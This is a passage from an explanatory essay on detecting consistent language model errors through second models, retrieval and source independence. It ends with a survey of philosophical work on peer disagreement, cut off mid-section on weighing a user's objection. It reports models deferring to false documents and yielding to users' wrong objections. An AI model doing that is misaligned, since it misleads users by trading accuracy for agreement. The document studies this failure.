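A second model can also help detect errors without answering the question. Tan and colleagues give it the question and the first model's answer, and record its internal activity as it processes them. A small classifier, trained on graded examples, uses this activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this estimate with one from a similar classifier for the first model.

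Adding the second model raised the AUROCs for detecting consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses, from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The combined detector's AUROCs were lower, at 0.79–0.88, on a different question set from the one used in training, but it still outperformed the first model's classifier in every case.

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger second model from a different series. In their comparison, size mattered more than series. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's classifier scored 0.825. Adding a small model raised this to 0.836 if it was another Qwen and to 0.845 if it was a Llama. Adding a model of about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 or 0.879. The large models may help simply because they can answer more of the questions correctly.

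Tan and colleagues' detector needs only one pass through the second model for each answer. Earlier checks, including a version of SAC3 that queries a second model, compare sampled answers from both models and need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. But those checks work with any model that answers questions, while the detector requires access to the second model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models.

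### Choosing a second model

Brand is a poor guide to which models make independent errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. On Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5's answers grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

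Choosing the model that disagrees most often isn't a good rule either, because weak models disagree with strong ones just by being wrong. Donghwan Kim found that one common measure of diversity among models was almost perfectly correlated with their average error rate. Once Kim adjusted for accuracy, the most reliable predictor of how well a vote would do was how often pairs of models were wrong on the same questions.

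The direct method is to take graded questions on which the first model is consistent and put them to each candidate. Two numbers matter: how often the candidate agrees with the first model's right answers, and how often it repeats the first model's wrong ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for agreement. The ratio for disagreement comes from the remaining shares in the same way. Three invented candidates show how the results can differ:

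| Second model | Agrees with right answers | Repeats wrong answers | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Disagreement divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, few shared errors | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 8 |
| Strong, many shared errors | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Weak | 60% | 10% | 6 | 2.3 |

The first candidate is the best choice for most purposes. The second gives a useful warning when it disagrees, but its agreement is little evidence that an answer is right. The weak model's agreement is the strongest evidence of the three, but that model would falsely flag 40% of the first model's right answers.

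As with self-agreement, the number of graded errors limits the precision. With 100 of them, the first candidate's ratio of 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1 to 6.8. The developer also has to repeat the measurement when either model changes.

The grading needs a real answer key rather than a third model's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against a stronger model's answers and found that this made the weaker models look too accurate, because errors they shared with the stronger model counted as correct. The effect was often larger when the two models came from the same company. Using a model's answers as the key would therefore hide the shared errors that the developer is trying to measure.

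A developer without graded questions could narrow the choice of models to ask by using a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed each pair of models' answers together. The compressed file is smaller when the two models' texts share many patterns. They then adjusted for how often each character occurs and compared the results with the models' shared errors on ten other tests.

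On all ten tests, pairs of models whose texts had less in common also shared fewer errors. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning on its own predicted almost nothing once accuracy was accounted for. The −0.22 correlation is weak, so compression can suggest which models to test first but can't replace testing them.

### Putting the question to it

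The second model should see only the question, in a new conversation, without the first model's answer or the user's objection. If it saw either one, it might yield to it, as GPT-4 yielded to the user's objection over rice, and its agreement would partly repeat what it had read. Tan and colleagues' detector is an exception, because its classifier learns from graded examples in which the second model has always seen the first model's answer.

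If the question depends on earlier parts of the conversation, the software has to restate it in full and should leave out the disputed claim. For example, it should ask "Which country produced the most rice in 2020?" rather than "Was India the largest producer of rice in 2020?", which contains the user's answer.

Disagreement from one strong second model will usually be a stronger signal than agreement. It is stronger exactly when the two shares in the table, for right answers and for wrong ones, add up to more than 100%. They do for both strong candidates but not for the weak one. The condition also fails for unanimity in large panels. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 40% of the questions that the majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong, so unanimity was a stronger signal than a dissenting vote.

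Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong, and the second may be less accurate. Switching to its answer would repeat the mistake of relying on a single model, so it is better to look the answer up.

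## Sampling answers with retrieved documents

A search on the rice question might find the FAO's table of harvests by country. That table can add evidence that ten more samples cannot, because the model's weights did not produce it. It would list China first even if the model had learned to answer India.

Retrieved documents are only partly independent of the model, since models learn from the same web that search engines cover. A search can return the same pages that taught the model a misconception. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. A page that repeats a common myth is therefore especially likely to mislead a model that has learned the myth.

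### Three ways to combine searching and sampling

The simplest form of retrieval-grounded sampling searches once and gives the same documents to every sample. If ten samples then agree, their agreement helps rule out a misreading, but if the documents contain an error, such as the wrong country, all ten will probably repeat it.

A second design runs a fresh search for each sample. Different queries can find different pages, so an answer based on one bad page may change. Ten similar queries may still return the same page ten times, so a developer should count distinct documents, not searches.

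The third design searches for evidence against the answer. If the model has answered China, the software looks for pages that name another country. This can be a much better test than looking for support, because many false claims have some support that is easy to find. For example, if a search for supporting pages succeeds for 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, finding support multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.4. If a search for contrary pages finds none for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, finding none multiplies the odds by 4.

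### Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, developed the second design furthest and borrowed a little from the third. Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, is for systems in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. At each step the model writes a thought and a query, and reads the three documents that the search returns. It works like this:

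1. The system answers the question once in the normal way, and the software stores the whole path of thoughts, queries and documents.
2. The software picks one of three changes at random, and a random step of the path at which to apply it.
3. The system continues from there, with new searches if it needs them, until it reaches an answer.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has ten new answers.
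5. The confidence score is the share of new answers that match the first one.

One of the changes rewords a search query but keeps the thought behind it, to test whether the answer depends on the query's wording. Another, critical rethinking, tells the model to reject everything it has retrieved as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, even if the documents were good, and to write a fundamentally different query. The last, answer validation, always starts from the end of the path. The model summarises its documents and checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question. If either check fails, it searches again.

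None of these changes is a direct search for a rival answer, so the method does not fully match the third design. Critical rethinking comes closest, but it challenges the documents rather than the answer.

The researchers tested five reasoning-and-search systems on three sets of questions and compared their method with several others. Four of the methods differ mainly in how much of the first path they keep:

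| Starting point for each new answer | Average AUROC | Distinct documents per question |
|---|---|---|
| The first path, with its documents kept | 0.71 | 6 |
| The question alone | 0.74 | 15 |
| A random point on the first path | 0.77 | 16 |
| A random point, with one of the three changes | 0.82 | 25 |

The top two rows roughly compare the first design with the second. Searching again brings a small gain, and the three changes add more. The full method scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and question set, and with three new answers it did about as well as the other methods did with ten. Soudani and colleagues credit the wider range of queries and documents. That is plausible, but the changes also alter the model's reasoning, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

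The reported AUROCs cover all wrong answers, including careless ones that plain resampling would catch, with no separate results for consistent errors. To decide when a model should hold firm, a developer would need to know how often the method exposes a wrong answer that the model repeats every time from memory.

All the documents also came from one 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so even 25 of them could share a gap or an editorial mistake. Most of the tests used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. With it, the five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so withholding every answer would have been right about 72% of the time. When the researchers used the score to decide whether to give or withhold an answer, they made the right choice 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the next-best method.

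### What retrieval does to stable errors

Ganesh and colleagues came closer to testing consistent errors, because they had already sorted each model's errors by whether they persisted when the prompt changed. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages found by keyword search and asked each question in ten paraphrased versions. Many stable errors became stable right answers, and many others became unstable. A smaller number of unstable answers became stable errors. They show these shifts in a diagram without percentages.

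Both of the main shifts are improvements for a system that sticks to its answer when its samples agree, because even wrong answers give it a reason to reconsider if they vary from sample to sample.

Rewording the question also changed which documents the search found. On Wiki-FACTOR, a set of statements drawn from Wikipedia, the documents changed for 24% to 29% of questions with stable right answers, depending on the model, and for 69% to 75% of those with unstable answers. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the search itself causes much of the instability. The evidence is weaker on their other set, FEVER, where rewording changed the documents for at least 80% of questions in every group.

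In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing the statement that a bar owner named Tarracino had retired in 1992. With retrieval, it switched to the correct year, 1989, but only for the paraphrases that led to the right document. In another example, the model had been consistently right from memory, but the question contained little useful information for the search. Some paraphrases brought back unrelated pages, and the model began to answer wrongly. The reliability of a dissenting answer therefore depends on the page retrieved. The experiment used keyword search and older models, so current systems may find the right page more often.

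### Searches that start from a belief

In both studies, the model's mistake could still bias the search. A model that has already answered "India" may search for "India rice production 2020", find several pages about India's harvest and treat them as confirmation.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measured this effect in small fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 very short documents. Because the facts were invented, the models could not answer from memory. In one test, the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, and the researchers recorded whether the model's searches still returned evidence against it.

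OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points of accuracy, and the share of trials in which it found any contrary evidence fell by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found that evidence about as often as before but still lost between 15 and 22 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were hardly affected. A drop in accuracy can come from searching too narrowly or from reading good results poorly, and a developer can tell which only by logging what the searches return.

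The wrong idea in this test came from the user, so the test provides little evidence about a model's own false beliefs. It does resemble a conversation in which a user has just objected. If the model can see the objection when it writes its search queries, the objection may determine which documents it finds.

Moving a document that supported the wrong answer to the top of the search results also made nine of the ten models adopt that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the software supplied all the evidence in full and the model did no searching, order had almost no effect in nine of the ten. Telling models to seek counter-evidence was unreliable. In some cases they opened more of it and became less accurate. It seems safer for the software to search for opposing evidence and give the model the full passages.

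### When a document contradicts the model

A model given a document can err by ignoring a correct one or by following a false one. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the second case in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* with 450 factual questions, most of them about creative works. Each question came with one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The last column uses only 100 of the questions.

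| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 switched from answers they had already given to the false answer about 71% of the time, even on well-known facts. A developer who gives every sample the same bad page should therefore expect nearly all of them to repeat its error.

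The models also deferred about as often on questions they had originally got right as on those they had got wrong. In a version that reminded each model of its earlier answer, Claude adopted the false sentence on 93% of the questions it had got right and 95% of those it had got wrong. For GPT-5.5, both figures were 98%. Only Llama kept its right answers clearly more often than its wrong ones.

All of these sentences were false, so the test can't show how often a model accepts a correction. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, included both kinds of claim. They asked models to judge claims that contradicted known facts, some of which counted as genuine updates in the experiment and some as false. After three differently worded reports of each claim, the models accepted these shares:

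| Model | Genuine updates accepted | False claims accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 51% | 1.0 |
| phi4 | 28% | 25% | 1.1 |

With 80 claims of each kind, even the ten-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. The model's acceptance of a report was almost no evidence that the report was right.

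The models resisted far more here than in Jeripity Venkata's test, probably because they were judging whether a claim was true rather than answering a question with a passage provided. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still drew on their own knowledge even when told to answer from a document that contradicted it, whereas Jeripity Venkata's five newer models followed such an instruction almost every time.

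Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule for choosing between the document's answer and the model's own can work everywhere. They changed only the facts supplied with each question. From memory, a Qwen3.5 model was right on 43% of the questions and wrong on 45%. With correct facts, methods that follow the document scored between 64 and 72, measured as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a false fact on the path to the answer, they scored between −57 and −74. So with these methods, correct documents cut the share of wrong answers from 45% to at most 18%, and false ones raised it to at least 57%.

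Following documents is therefore a good policy only when most of them are right. A method that scores 70 on right documents and −70 on wrong ones would average 56 if 90% of the documents were right, and 0 if half were. Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs an estimate of how often its documents are right, and separate evidence about the document and the model. The size of the disagreement between the document and the model can't replace these. In one of their tests, a standard measure of how far a false document moved the model's predictions averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

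The researchers' own system prompts the model six times to recall information about the facts in the document, and gives more weight to statements that recur. On questions that Qwen could answer unaided, this raised its accuracy when given false documents from 8% to 67%. They found no gain on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. Self-agreement is useful here as one input among several, although a consistent error would still recur in all six runs.

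### Pages that copy one another

Several pages that agree may all repeat the same report. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is higher because the sample left out many of the matching articles.

Suppose a search on the rice question finds five pages. Three name India, but all reprint the same agency report. The other two name China and have separate origins. Suppose also that such a report names the right country 80% of the time and the other country 20% of the time, so each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 4.

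| Method of counting | Evidence for India | Evidence for China | Probability of China, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page counts | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 20% |
| Each origin counts once | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 80% |

If the developer counts origins instead of pages, the likely answer changes from India to China. If both China pages took their figure from the same FAO table, each answer would have one origin and the odds would be even. The developer would then have to judge which origin is more reliable.

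Some models are more likely to accept a claim when several pages repeat it, even if the pages are copies. When Metales and colleagues made up claims about invented people, phi4 accepted 21% of the false ones after one report and 90% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. For Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims with the same note. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that an instruction about shared sources can also make models give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

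Removing the copies before the model reads anything worked better. In a test with real articles into which the researchers had inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the copied false claims when it saw every report, and 9% when it saw one report from each group of copies. Removing the copies also lowered the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, that share fell by 10 points.

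However, software can't find every copy. The text-matching tool caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a later article introduces new names, caught most of the AI rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source. Some sources share an origin without sharing any wording. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with medical papers that report on the same clinical trial. Language models tend to count these papers as separate evidence.

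### Pages written by AI

A page that a language model wrote can undo the main advantage of searching, because its content may come from the same weights as the answer, or from a model with similar training. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions, most of which asked for a comparison of products, places or people. An AI-text detector classed 38.9% of the pages as at least partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, though such detectors make mistakes. The share was lower (21% to 28%) for questions that did not ask for a comparison.

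Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, then simulated a model that retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. In 79.6% of the simulations, it ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one test, all ten responses initially listed the same items for 3% of the comparison questions. After one article by the model replaced one of the original pages, this rose to 23%, without any new information about the world. These questions had no single right answer, so the study doesn't measure how often the process makes a model wrong.

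AI-written pages aren't necessarily less accurate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, had a model write 20 new articles for each question by combining ten pages from Google's results. The new articles made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten search results. Accuracy stayed close to 70%, and the AI articles were correct more often than the original pages. But the 20 articles contained only material from the original ten pages and whatever the model had added. A developer who counted them as 20 more sources would make the same mistake as with the reprints.

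### A procedure for checking a disputed answer

When a user disputes an answer that the model gives consistently, the system can search in a way that avoids most of these problems:

1. **Search neutrally.** The software sends the question itself, "Which country produced the most rice in 2020?", in two or three wordings. The queries contain neither the model's answer nor the user's.
2. **Search for the user's claim too.** A separate query looks for evidence that India was the largest producer. If the neutral search has found only pages that name China, this one gives the user's answer a fair chance. The system reads as many results from it as from the neutral search.
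3. **Trace each source to its origin.** The software follows links, agency credits and the names of datasets, then groups pages that rest on the same report. A page that names no source, or that looks AI-written, shouldn't count as a separate origin.
4. **Read one passage per origin.** A model in a new conversation receives all the passages in full and judges which answer each one supports. It should not see the original answer or the objection.
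5. **Show the user the passage.** The reply quotes the sentence or table row that decides the question, with its origin and date. Users can then check it against any source of their own.

As with a second model, a developer should test the whole procedure on graded questions that the model answers consistently. The test also estimates how often the retrieved documents are right, a figure that Pham and Tran's argument requires.

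Showing the user the passage also catches errors that the other steps miss. A model could treat a page saying that India leads in rice exports as support for the objection, but a user who reads the passage can see that it answers a different question.

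## Whether rechecking your own work entitles you to discount someone who disagrees

Counting copies as separate sources is an old mistake. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers a traveller who is unsure when a train leaves and calls to mind a page of the timetable to check. If nothing can test that mental picture, it can't confirm the first memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes the general principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

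How much a check is worth depends on which mistakes would change its result. If a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8 in your copy of a newspaper, a second copy will probably reveal it. But more copies can't reveal a reporter's mistake, because it appears in all of them.

### Two diners and a bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20% tip. One diner does the sum in his head and gets $43 each. His friend does the same and gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agreed. When they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen argues that the diner should now think $45 about as likely as $43.

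The diner's feeling of certainty doesn't favour his answer, because his friend feels sure too. Christensen compares the two to a pair of watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of the watches doesn't make it more accurate. Before doing the sum, the diner would have said that he and his friend were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. He also knew then that he would find his own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now gives him no new reason to favour himself.

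Disagreement can undermine even extreme confidence. In another of Christensen's cases, each ticket in a million-ticket lottery carries three numbers, whose sum is entered in the draw. The diner adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket, finds that the sum doesn't match the winning number and is 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. She then adds them up herself and says that it won.

Christensen thinks the diner's confidence should fall sharply, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose each of them makes a mistake in 1% of such sums. One possibility is that the ticket won, which had a one-in-a-million chance, and he added wrongly. The other is that the ticket lost, she added wrongly, and her mistake happened to produce the winning number, which also had about a one-in-a-million chance. These are about equally likely, so he should be only about 50% sure that the ticket lost.

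### What careful checking adds

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen revises the restaurant case, drawing on examples by Jennifer Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances. This time the diner works the sum out on paper, checks it, and repeats it in several ways on a reliable calculator. He feels alert throughout and gets $43 every time. His friend appears to have been just as careful, but she announces $45. Many people think the diner can stay nearly as confident as before, and Christensen largely agrees.

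The checks matter because they would have caught a slip. When two people disagree after doing a sum once in their heads, a slip is by far the most likely explanation. After careful checking, a slip is so unlikely that stranger explanations become more probable, such as that one of them is drunk, joking or not really checking.

At this point the diner can use what Lackey calls personal information. He knows that he isn't joking and has a fair idea of whether he is drunk, but he can't be as sure about his friend. He had the same information when they did the sum in their heads, but it hardly mattered then because an ordinary slip was much more likely than a joke or drunkenness.

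Some invented numbers show how the two features work together. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the friend's answer is wrong for some strange reason. The diner can rule out most such reasons in his own case, which leaves a 0.001% chance that his answer is wrong for one of them. The last column assumes that one of the two answers is right.

| How they worked | Diner's chance of an ordinary error | Friend's chance of an ordinary error | Chance that the diner is right |
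|---|---|---|---|
| Both did the sum once in their heads | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Both checked carefully in several ways | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| Both checked carefully, each from a handwritten copy of the total | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Diner checked from a handwritten copy, friend from the printed bill | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |

The last two rows show what happens when every check repeats the same mistake. Suppose the bill is $187, but the diner writes down $178. Every calculation he does from his note will give $43 each, although the right answer is $45. The checks confirm his arithmetic, but the error is in his note. If he learns that his friend worked from the printed bill, he should expect her to be right, however many times he has repeated the sum.

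Checking by a different method can be much more useful. In another version of the restaurant story, the friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks the diner can safely reject her answer, because comparing a share with the total is far less error-prone than mental arithmetic. The diner would also have rejected his own answer if it had come to $450.

Even after careful checking, the diner's 90% depends on what he knows about himself. A waiter who watched both of them check would have no reason to prefer either answer, and the friend could also reason that she was sober and serious. *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (Machuca, 2021) describes relying on such self-knowledge as a common reaction to disagreement. If the diner became certain that his friend was sincere and had been as clear-headed as he was, the odds would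 be even again.

### The independence principle

Christensen draws a rule he calls Independence from such cases. A person deciding how much weight to give someone else's belief about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about it. The rule forbids the diner to argue, "The answer is $43, she says $45, so she must have made a mistake." Anyone could use that argument to dismiss whoever disagrees with them, including a beginner who disagrees with every expert in a field.

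Adam Elga reaches a similar rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On his "equal weight view", a person who learns of a disagreement should set aside their detailed reasoning about the disputed question and judge from the circumstances of the disagreement how likely they are to be right. If the other person is a friend who can't think straight in the heat, and the weather was hot, the answer might be 80%. Despite its name, the view requires equal weight only when the two people are equally likely to be right in the circumstances.

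Such views are "conciliatory" because they often require a person to move towards the other person's opinion. "Steadfast" views more often let people keep their confidence.

Sosa and Lackey think that the careful-checking case refutes Independence. The diner's only reason to suspect his friend is that she said $45, and his only reason to reject $45 is his own calculation. Christensen answers that the diner doesn't need the result of the calculation. Even before seeing the bill, he could have reasoned that two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so if they did, something strange would probably have happened, and he could rule out more of the strange explanations for himself than for her.

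This is a good answer for the restaurant, but it relies on a distinction between facts about one's reasoning and the reasoning itself, and that distinction can blur. "I checked the sum four times" is clearly a fact about the reasoning, but describing every step in full would amount to doing the sum again. Elga deals with this by requiring people to describe the circumstances only in general terms, such as how much scratch paper each person had, so that someone could judge those circumstances without working through the question.

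### The case for holding firm

Thomas Kelly thinks conciliatory views give too little weight to the evidence a person had before the disagreement. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he defends the total evidence view. On this view, what a person is justified in believing after a disagreement depends on all their evidence, including their original evidence and the fact that someone disagrees.

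Christensen discusses two of Kelly's cases. In the first, two equally capable people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly says 20%, and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as if they had judged the evidence equally well. In the second, the evidence again supports 20%, but the two people say 70% and 90%. Compromising at 80% would leave them as wrong on average as before, and Kelly denies that it would make their belief reasonable.

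Christensen agrees that 80% isn't reasonable, but replies that a rule for responding to disagreement can't be expected to repair every earlier mistake. The two people have responded properly to each other, but they still have the original evidence, which gives them a separate reason to lower their estimate. He thinks the person who judged correctly in the first case is right to move to 50%. Disagreement from an equal is evidence that she has made a mistake, and it can be reasonable to follow evidence that turns out to be misleading.

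His best support for this is an imaginary drug trial. A volunteer has a 50% chance of having taken a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. The volunteer then solves an algebra problem and feels clear-headed. Even if the solution is flawless, the volunteer should be much less confident in it than usual. A bystander who solved the same problem would have no reason for this doubt. So evidence about a person's own thinking can require that person to doubt a conclusion that the original evidence fully supports.

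The example shows why it is hard to use the correctness of one's reasoning as a reason to hold firm, because someone who has reasoned badly will usually think they have reasoned well. A steadfast philosopher can answer that a standard for judging beliefs doesn't have to work as advice. That is fair in theory, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two confident people is mistaken, particularly when they are one of the two.

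Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, rejects both the view that disagreement between equals always matters and the view that it never does. She argues that its force depends particularly on how much confidence a person was justified in having and what they know about their own situation. This accounts for both restaurant cases. When the diner has only done the sum in his head, his answer is moderately justified, so the disagreement matters a lot. After careful checking he has much more justification, and his personal information lets him keep his answer.

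Lackey and Christensen therefore agree about what the diner should do and disagree mainly about whether Independence holds. Lackey's account needs a clear standard for when confidence is justified enough. Besong objects that her view gives the wrong answer in some cases, and that weaker versions of it don't make clear when justified confidence matters. The handwritten bill still seems straightforward, because if the diner knows that every check started from his own note, he isn't justified in trusting the result more than he trusts the note.

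### Where a record of past reliability fits

These philosophers can all use a record of who has been right before, but in different ways. For Elga, it helps set the probability that a person would be right if a disagreement arose, and this probability determines how far that person should change their view. Kelly uses it to establish that two people are equally reliable in general, though he thinks the evidence about the disputed question can still favour one of them. For Lackey, a good record would presumably matter because it helps justify a person's confidence.

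The most useful evidence is how often each person was right when the two disagreed, because a high overall success rate can mislead. Suppose the diner gets 95% of his sums right, his friend gets 99% of hers right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the diner is right only 16% of the time.

In a 2007 paper, Christensen describes two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate, but each occasionally "sees" the wrong answer. Christensen says that if they disagree about a number, each should become less confident because their records are equally good, even if their own answer still seems obvious.

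### Why a source can't certify itself

You can't establish that you are a better judge than a friend by comparing answers and assuming that the friend is usually the one who is wrong. Elga shows this with a series of horse races. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch each race and decide which horse won, but they never learn the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them was entitled to be 70% confident of being right. After 100 disagreements, treating each as a separate 70% chance, that person would be more than 99.99% confident of having made fewer mistakes.

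This is absurd, because the two friends have only compared their opinions with each other. Even if one of them was the better judge, the comparison would give no evidence of it. Elga concludes that neither was entitled to more than 50% confidence at the start, unless there was some other reason to think one of them was the better judge.

The argument has the same form as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give a person knowledge even if they don't know that it is reliable. Suppose someone with good colour vision looks at a red wall and so knows that it is red. They could note that the wall looked red and that it was red, and count this as a success for their eyes. After enough walls they would have an apparently perfect record, without ever comparing their vision with anything else. Jonathan Vogel called this procedure "bootstrapping", and Stewart Cohen called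 what it produces "easy knowledge".

Bootstrapping fails because the test has only one possible result. If the wall had been white but looked red, the person would still have recorded a success. Looking at the same wall twice is slightly different, because it could look a different colour the second time. If it looks the same, the person has some evidence that their vision is consistent, but they could have seen the wrong colour both times.

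Defenders of the steadfast view don't have to endorse bootstrapping. Kelly could say that the original evidence about a disputed claim sometimes gives one person a real advantage. The horse-race argument is strongest against people who give their own judgement extra weight just because it is their own. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* treats Kelly's appeal to evidence as a serious challenge but still concludes that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

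### When more people agree

The diner might also ask others at the table whether they agree. Whether their agreement should count depends on how they reached it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers would not be strong support, because they would have said the same thing if the guru had been wrong.

Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio. When a leader makes a claim and a follower agrees, the combined evidence is worth

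leader's ratio × P(follower agrees | leader is right) / P(follower agrees | leader is wrong)

For a follower who always agrees, the second part is 1/1, so the follower adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the leader 80% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong, because whether they dissent doesn't depend on the truth.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication follows from the rules of probability, but real followers may not fit the description, because people who rely on someone else often use some judgement of their own.

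Lackey makes this objection in a later paper. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with the example of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad looks for mistakes before copying, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement can support her answer even though he got it from her. Lackey accepts that his agreement adds no support if he copies blindly, but she attributes this to his irrationality rather than to a general rule about dependence.

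An example shows how much a critical copier's agreement can add. Suppose Beth is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Chad never changes a right answer, and he corrects half of her mistakes. He is then twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. This fits Goldman's formula, which gives a follower's agreement no weight only if he is equally likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. Lackey's examples are therefore a good reason not to dismiss everyone who relies on someone else, but they don't refute the formula.

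Barnett replies to Lackey with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. They may each have discovered it separately. If they never misapply it, they will all give the same answer about any chicken, so a million answers provide no more evidence than one. If one person uses a different method that is also 90% reliable and gets the opposite answer, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely.

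Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. He also describes a case in which random variation hides one opinion's dependence on another. Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on any number from one to five, and gives the opposite answer on a six. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty and he is usually right, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only about the die roll from his. Similarly, another sample from a language model adds nothing for someone who already knows how often the model gives that answer.

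### What the competing views have in common

Philosophers on opposite sides of the main dispute agree that additional opinions add little unless they are independent. Barnett quotes Elga as calling it uncontroversial that a further opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of the others, and Kelly as writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Lackey rejects any general rule of this kind, but she too gives no extra weight to someone who merely parrots another person.

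None of the views lets the diner discount his friend just because he has reached $43 again. According to Christensen, a friend who also got $43 would give the diner a reason to be more confident, but noticing that he got $43 himself would not. Getting $43 again can show that he didn't slip the first time only if the second attempt would have avoided the slip. For Kelly, the evidence on the bill could justify holding firm. For Lackey, the diner's justified confidence and what he knows about himself could together do so, but repeating a faulty method can't justify that confidence.

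Elga and Christensen still differ from Kelly about someone who has judged the evidence correctly, but has no independent reason to think so, when an equal disagrees with them. Elga and Christensen would have that person give up much of their confidence, while Kelly would let them keep more. This difference matters less when the two people can find new evidence. The diner and his friend, for example, can check the total on the printed bill together.

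## Weighing the objection and deciding whether to hold firm

A user's objection is evidence about the model's answer. Like agreement, it has a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the user objects to wrong answers with how often the same user objects to right ones:

strength of an objection = P(user objects | answer is wrong) / P(user objects | answer is right)

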